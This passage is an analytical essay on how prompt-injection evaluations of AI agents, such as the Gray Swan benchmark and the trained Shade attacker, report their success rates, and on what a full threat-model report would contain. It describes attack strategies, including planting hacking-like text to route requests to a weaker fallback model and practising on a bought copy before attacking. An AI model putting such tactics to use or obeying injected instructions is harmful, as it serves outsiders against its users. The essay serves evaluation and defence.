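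Memory creates another difficulty, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Meta allows an agent to change properties partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then switching off external communication before opening internal systems. But if the agent saves a note from a hostile web page, a later session could combine that note with private data and external communication. A developer can prevent this by treating the agent's notes as untrustworthy input, but then every session that reads them has the first property from the start.

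## How evaluations report their channel assumptions and what a full report would say

A company choosing a model for its email assistant can look up how often testers got that model to follow injected instructions. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports rates from 0% to 57%. In every test, an outsider's instructions reach an agent through content it reads during a task. The tests differ in the attacker's skill, the number of tries, the safeguards in place and which model answers.

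| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, without probes | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
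| Browser, with auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Probes inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, made the benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 37 scenarios are based on public competitions, including the one Dziemian and colleagues described. The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Gray Swan picked 1,804 of the competitors' attacks, all of which had worked on many models. Each attempt therefore reuses an attack already written against another model, and the attacker learns nothing from Fable 5.1's replies.

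The 1.0% is an average of very different results. At 15 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.1% for agents operating a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. An email assistant resembles the tool-use agents if it works entirely through tools, and the screen agents if it clicks through a webmail page. If half the scenarios had involved a screen, the same model would have scored above 2%. The figures are also imprecise, because only five of 7,124 runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, the true rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

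For the coding tests, Gray Swan used Shade, a program that learns to write attacks. Gray Swan trained the earlier version on 40 scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On Fable 5.1, with the same scenarios and 200 attempts at each, the success rate was 9.26% for the earlier version and 56.87% for the stronger one. A threat model that lists only the attacker's channels and number of attempts would describe both versions identically.

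The most vulnerable area also differed, with computer use the weakest in the benchmark and coding by far the weakest against Shade. A company that read only the benchmark results might protect its computer-use agent and neglect its coding agent.

### Which model answered

When a classifier detects signs of dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, an older model can answer the request instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

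If a share f of requests goes to the substitute, the overall rate is

$$\text{ASR} = f\,p_{\text{substitute}} + (1-f)\,p_{\text{direct}}$$

With f at 0.64, an overall rate of 56.87% and no direct successes, attacks on Opus 4.8 must have worked about 89% of the time. In the test with the earlier attacker, 95% of valid responses came from Opus 4.8, so the 9.26% listed for Fable 5.1 almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

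We can't conclude that Fable 5.1 is immune to these attacks, because the classifier diverted the requests that looked like cyberattacks and may have left Fable 5.1 with the milder ones. A fair comparison would give both models the same requests with the fallback switched off. Outside testers can't easily do this because, for security reasons, Anthropic now requires them to keep the blocking classifiers on.

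The fallback also gives an outsider a kind of influence that threat models usually leave out. The classifier reacts to a request's content, and the outsider writes part of it, so planting text that looks like hacking might get the request moved to a more vulnerable model. Nobody has shown an attacker doing this on purpose, but Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers interact badly and says it is working on the problem.

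Falling back to Opus 4.8 made a negligible difference in the benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs it answered and 0.07% of those Fable 5.1 answered. In the browser test, however, Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks.

### Safeguards and settings

Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios broken at least once fell only from 38 to 36. In a scenario with the average success rate, the attacker would need about two tries without probes and eight with them. That is a large improvement only if the company notices the seven failed attempts.

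Changing the attacker or adding probes also changes which model looks safest. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the coding tests when each model reasoned before answering.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
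| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 is second-best against the earlier attacker and worst against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 is the most robust model in the first two columns, but Fable 5.1 overtakes it when the probes are on. Probes help Sonnet 5 much less than the other models.

In the browser test, professional testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models. Anthropic chose environments where the agent was certain to encounter the attack, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never opens the hostile page. The 2.64% comes from a setting labelled "without safeguards", in which Anthropic switched off the probes. Claude Cowork, the product used for the test, always runs the probes, so no Cowork user faces these conditions. The figure may still matter to a company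 that builds its own browser agent on the same model, but the company would need to find out whether its agent gets the probes.

Anthropic reports both settings, which lets readers separate the model's resistance from the product's. A report that gave only the 0% would be accurate for people using Cowork with auto mode but could mislead everyone else. The 0% is based on 1,100 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 0.3% per attempt.

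Settings can also differ from their labels. Gray Swan found that in tests for earlier system cards, runs marked "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models reason before answering, because the API's default had changed and the test software hadn't set the option. Against the stronger coding attacker, Sonnet 5's rate was 19.47% with reasoning and 40.30% without it, so this mistake can cut the measured rate by about half. Testers can avoid it by recording the settings the service actually used, as well as the ones they intended.

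### From one attempt to many

In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time. If every attempt in every scenario had that chance independently, the rate at 15 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{15} = 8.6\%$$

Gray Swan measured 6.5%. A gap in this direction is what one would expect when scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has its own success chance p<sub>i</sub>, and p̄ is the average of these, then

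$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The two sides are equal only if k is 1 or all the chances are the same. Otherwise, some attempts are wasted on scenarios the attacker has already broken, while the resistant ones stay unbroken.

Fable 5's results fit well with a simple pattern in which each attempt has a 5.1% chance of success in 12% of scenarios (four or five of the 37) and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.6%, and the predicted rates of 4.9% at 10 attempts and 6.5% at 15 match the measurements. Other patterns would fit too, and the published figures are rounded. The choice of pattern matters for a persistent attacker, because this one predicts a 12% success rate at 100 attempts, while equal chances in every scenario would give 45%.

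An older model shows the effect over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate is therefore nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the rate for 100.

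Successes cluster partly because some harmful actions fit the user's task better than others. An agent that is already moving files may not refuse to move one more. The type of product also matters, since most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the benchmark involved operating a screen. Attempts at the same scenario may also be similar, so when one fails, the next is likely to fail for the same reason.

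Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of the runs answered by a fallback model and 1.43% of those Fable 5 answered itself. Any average of these rates must be above 1%, yet the rate for a single attempt is 0.6%. The likeliest explanation is that the 0.6% gives every scenario equal weight while the other two figures give every run equal weight, so scenarios with more attacks count for more. The difference matters over repeated attempts. If 60% of runs fell back, the average per run would be 1.25%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that rate would predict a 17% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 8.6% for the 0.6% rate. A sentence on how the testers averaged the results would resolve the discrepancy.

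### The same benchmark in different months

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model on a benchmark with the same name. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and Gray Swan had tested the model with fallback. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much each change contributed. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5.1's September figure would show a drop in the attack success rate from 2.0% to 1.0%, but the September results for both models show a drop from 4.8% to 1.0%.

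Comparisons between developers are harder still. In the September results, the most robust model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their misuse classifiers on but without protections specific to injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. The gaps are large enough that Claude's lead is probably real, but their exact size doesn't reflect the models alone.

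Anthropic also left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the rates are for a model that nobody has yet studied closely, and people will have done so soon after release.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of single attempts that fail, the attack success rate is 2.87%. The rate of at least one success within 15 attempts could then be anywhere from 2.87%, if attacks always succeed in the same scenarios, to 35%, if every scenario has the same chance of a successful attack. Comparing 2.87% with Fable 5.1's 0.1% doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is 29 times as safe, because the attacks and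 scenarios are different.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) usefully separates prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider, from jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. It also divides jailbreaks into fixed prompts and longer conversations, which is useful because a user gains a lot from seeing replies and trying again. VentureBeat cites a test of the older GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figures.

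Tests of two recent Claude models confirm that results for one kind of attacker don't carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reported, but it refused malicious requests from users least often of the models tested. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, refused harmful computer-use tasks more often than Opus 5.5 but resisted injection less well on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating a screen. An employer worried about dishonest staff could reasonably choose a different model from an employer worried about hostile emails.

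All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company using Fable 5.2 can't assume the earlier results still hold, particularly since many of them depended on the fallback model and the classifier that triggers it.

### What a success rate is an estimate of

In a January 2026 paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often estimate different quantities. They give the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on an old drug survive for three. These figures would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because they measure survival over different periods. The researchers say attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable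 and each test measures its own quantity accurately.

To define the quantity, they propose a *probabilistic threat model*, written

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here s is the true standard of success, which the judge in a test only approximates. D is a distribution over attack goals, from which the test's scenarios are a sample. C covers the conditions, including the attacker's constraints, resources and information. A fourth choice, aggregation, determines how results for single attempts combine into a result for each goal. With k attempts per goal, and success meaning that at least one works, the quantity is

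$$\alpha_k = P_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts at } g \text{ meets } s \text{, under } \mathcal{C}\big]$$

This accounts for most of the differences among the Fable 5.1 results. The two coding attackers share s, D and k but differ in C. The benchmark and the coding tests differ in D as well. Within one coding test, the per-attempt and per-scenario success rates come from the same data and differ only in aggregation. A model has a defined attack success rate only after someone has chosen all four elements, so none of these numbers is its "real" rate.

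D is easy to neglect. Forty coding scenarios can support a claim about coding agents in general only if they resemble the work such agents do. Testers tend, for good reasons, to pick scenarios in which an attack would be serious or interesting, so the result is an average over those scenarios rather than over the agents' ordinary work.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote the definition for jailbreaks, in which the attacker is a user who sends prompts, though they say the approach extends to other evaluations. For injection, C has to include much more, namely the channels the attacker can write to, the safeguards and the rule for switching models. The tester has to list these because the definition doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. This matters less for the browser test, because a program checks whether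 the harmful action took place.

Their framework doesn't require every attack test to produce a comparable rate. Testers may only want to find out whether a failure is possible, and one documented success shows that it is. But it is misleading to publish the share of attempts that succeeded in such a search as if it estimated a risk.

### How much access testers need

A developer may want to go further and use a test in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. For that purpose, the testers need at least the access that real attackers have. As with V(S), the best success rate through a set of channels S, extra access can't lower what an attacker can achieve. If every strategy open to the real attacker is also open to the tester, then

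$$V_{\text{real}} \le V_{\text{tester}}$$

and a low value for the tester would limit the danger from the real attacker, provided the testers searched hard enough to come close to it.

The rule applies to each kind of access separately, so extra attempts don't make up for a missing channel. If testers can send the email assistant a thousand emails but can't put a page on the web, a low attack success rate is no evidence that the assistant resists attacks through web pages. Extra attempts don't make up for missing knowledge or feedback either. Testers who see only a final pass or fail get less feedback than a real attacker who has bought the same assistant and can watch it respond.

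The earlier coding attacker had far more tries than most outsiders would get, and it knew the test scenarios. But it falls short of this rule because Gray Swan trained it against older Claude models and didn't retrain it on Fable 5.1. A determined attacker with an API account could do that retraining, so a rate from this test is not an upper limit, even though Anthropic calls the overall threat model "deliberately permissive".

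Government bodies have supplied parts of a common standard. NIST's taxonomy gives testers shared terms for an attacker's write access and knowledge, but it does not provide a form for reporting results. The British and American institutes that helped create the Gray Swan benchmark have in effect standardised a set of scenarios and attacks. Developers who use the benchmark still have to state which safeguards were on and which model they tested.

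### The items in a full report

The probabilistic threat model can be used to work out what a report on injection needs to include. For the success standard s, the report must state a precise goal. For the distribution D, it must say which products the scenarios resemble. For C, it must separately describe the attacker's identity, write access to each channel, the channels used together, knowledge, attempts and feedback. It must also describe the tested system, including its safeguards, its settings and the model that answered each request. For aggregation, it must give both the rate per attempt and the rate per scenario. Finally, it should list the channels that a real attacker could use but the testers didn't.

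Evaluations have to state an adversary's write access by channel because product categories are too broad. Anthropic groups its results into coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Within coding alone, Guo and colleagues found that success rates for a single goal ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on where the instruction appeared. A company that installs strangers' tools needs different numbers from one that only reads strangers' code.

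The table fills in these items for an invented test of the office email assistant. The attacker is the outsider, who can send up to ten emails and has bought a copy of the assistant to practise on.

| Item | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | An outsider who wants a confidential message sent to an outside address. Success counts only if the message leaves the company. |
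| Write access | Email text, attached images and one web page. No access to the system prompt, the conversation history, the employee's messages, the seed or the latent state. |
| Channels used together | Email text alone, and all three channels together. The other five combinations weren't tested. |
| Knowledge | Black-box access to an identical copy. The outsider doesn't know the employee's request. |
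| Attempts and feedback | Ten emails per scenario, after unlimited practice on the copy. No replies from the real assistant. |
| Safeguards and settings | Injection probes on. No human approval for outgoing mail. Default temperature, reasoning on, confirmed from the service's logs. |
| Model that answered | In the test of all three channels, the main model in 540 attempts and a substitute in 60. |
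| Results | Email text alone: 5 of 600 attempts, in 2 of 60 scenarios. All three: 9 of 600 attempts, in 4 of 60 scenarios. |
| Successes by model | With all three channels, 2 through the main model and 7 through the substitute. |
| Matching deployments | The desktop assistant with its October system prompt. Not the phone version, which works from screenshots. |
| Untested channels | The supplier document library and the assistant's saved notes, both of which an outsider could reach. |

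In the test of all three channels, 1.5% of attempts succeeded, and 6.7% of scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, 14% of scenarios would have had one. The successes are therefore concentrated in a few scenarios, and the company should look at what the four broken ones have in common. The substitute failed in 7 of 60 attempts (11.7%) and the main model in 2 of 540 (0.4%). Replacing the substitute looks like the obvious repair, but the company would then have to repeat the test, because the main model might also have failed on the requests that went to the substitute.

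An advertisement could truthfully describe the same results as "98.5% robust". From that, the company's security staff would not learn that most of the failures came through another model, that ten emails are enough to break one scenario in fifteen, or that nobody had tested the document library.

The report should also state whether the testers guaranteed that the web page would appear in the assistant's search results. If they did, readers can multiply the attack's success rate by their own estimate of how often a hostile page would be retrieved.

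A report is also more useful if the developer states in advance what result would change its plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't do this in its tests for biological risk, where scores rise with each model and the company then judges that they aren't yet high enough. Injection tests are open to the same objection. For the email assistant, the company might decide beforehand to require human approval for all outgoing mail if more than one scenario in 60 is broken.

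The items in the table don't require a new kind of research. Testers have most of this information while they run the test, but it is hard to recover later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse.

Developers already write threat models for other dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on threat modelling for biological and chemical risks.

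### Whether permissive tests exaggerate the risk

Anthropic argues that the Shade results overstate the danger in practice. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's system, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

This is a good argument against reading 56.87% as the chance that the next hostile file will hijack a coding agent, but a weaker reason to disregard the result. Many companies use the same few coding agents with their standard settings, so an attacker can buy one, practise on it, and send the victim only an attack that worked. For that attacker, the relevant figure is the share of scenarios that can be broken at all (38 of 40) multiplied by the chance that a successful attack works again. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on Claude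 and GPT models worked again at least half the time. These figures would suggest a success rate of around 48% on the first attempt the victim sees, if the practice copy closely matches the target.

An outsider can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At the computer-use rate of 0.07% per attempt, 10,000 emails would produce seven successes on average, and no recipient would see more than one email.

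The objection is therefore strongest for a private system with unusual tools that no outsider can copy, and weakest for a popular product with default settings. A developer can address it by publishing both a strict test and a permissive one and describing who could realistically meet the conditions of each. Dropping the permissive test would leave only fixed attacks, which Anthropic warns can create a false sense of security. On Fable 5.1, the fixed coding attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, but that rate did not predict the result against a trained attacker.

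### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Some of the items could help an attacker. Anthropic reported that the successful attacks in one coding test all came through Opus 4.8 and that the cyber classifier sent the requests there, which someone might use to design an attack. A list of untested channels is more sensitive, since the defences may be weakest there.

Most of the items carry little of this risk. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test used 200 attempts, that the judge was a program, that the results are averages over scenarios, or that outsiders can write emails. The dangerous material is the text of working attacks, and a report can describe what the attacker controlled without printing any of it. Anthropic's card does this for every test in the first table.

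The fallback is a harder case, but disclosing it seems worthwhile. An attacker with an ordinary account could probably discover it by experiment, though publication saves them the trouble. Most customers would never run those experiments, and if they know about the fallback they can turn on probes, limit what the agent may do or ask for a different substitute.

When the only fix is one the developer hasn't made yet, it is reasonable to delay publishing the full details. The developer could give them to government testers and affected customers first, then publish them once the fix is in place. Until then, the public report can state that the published results leave out a channel, without explaining why. That is still better than reporting an overall rate that readers will assume covers every channel.
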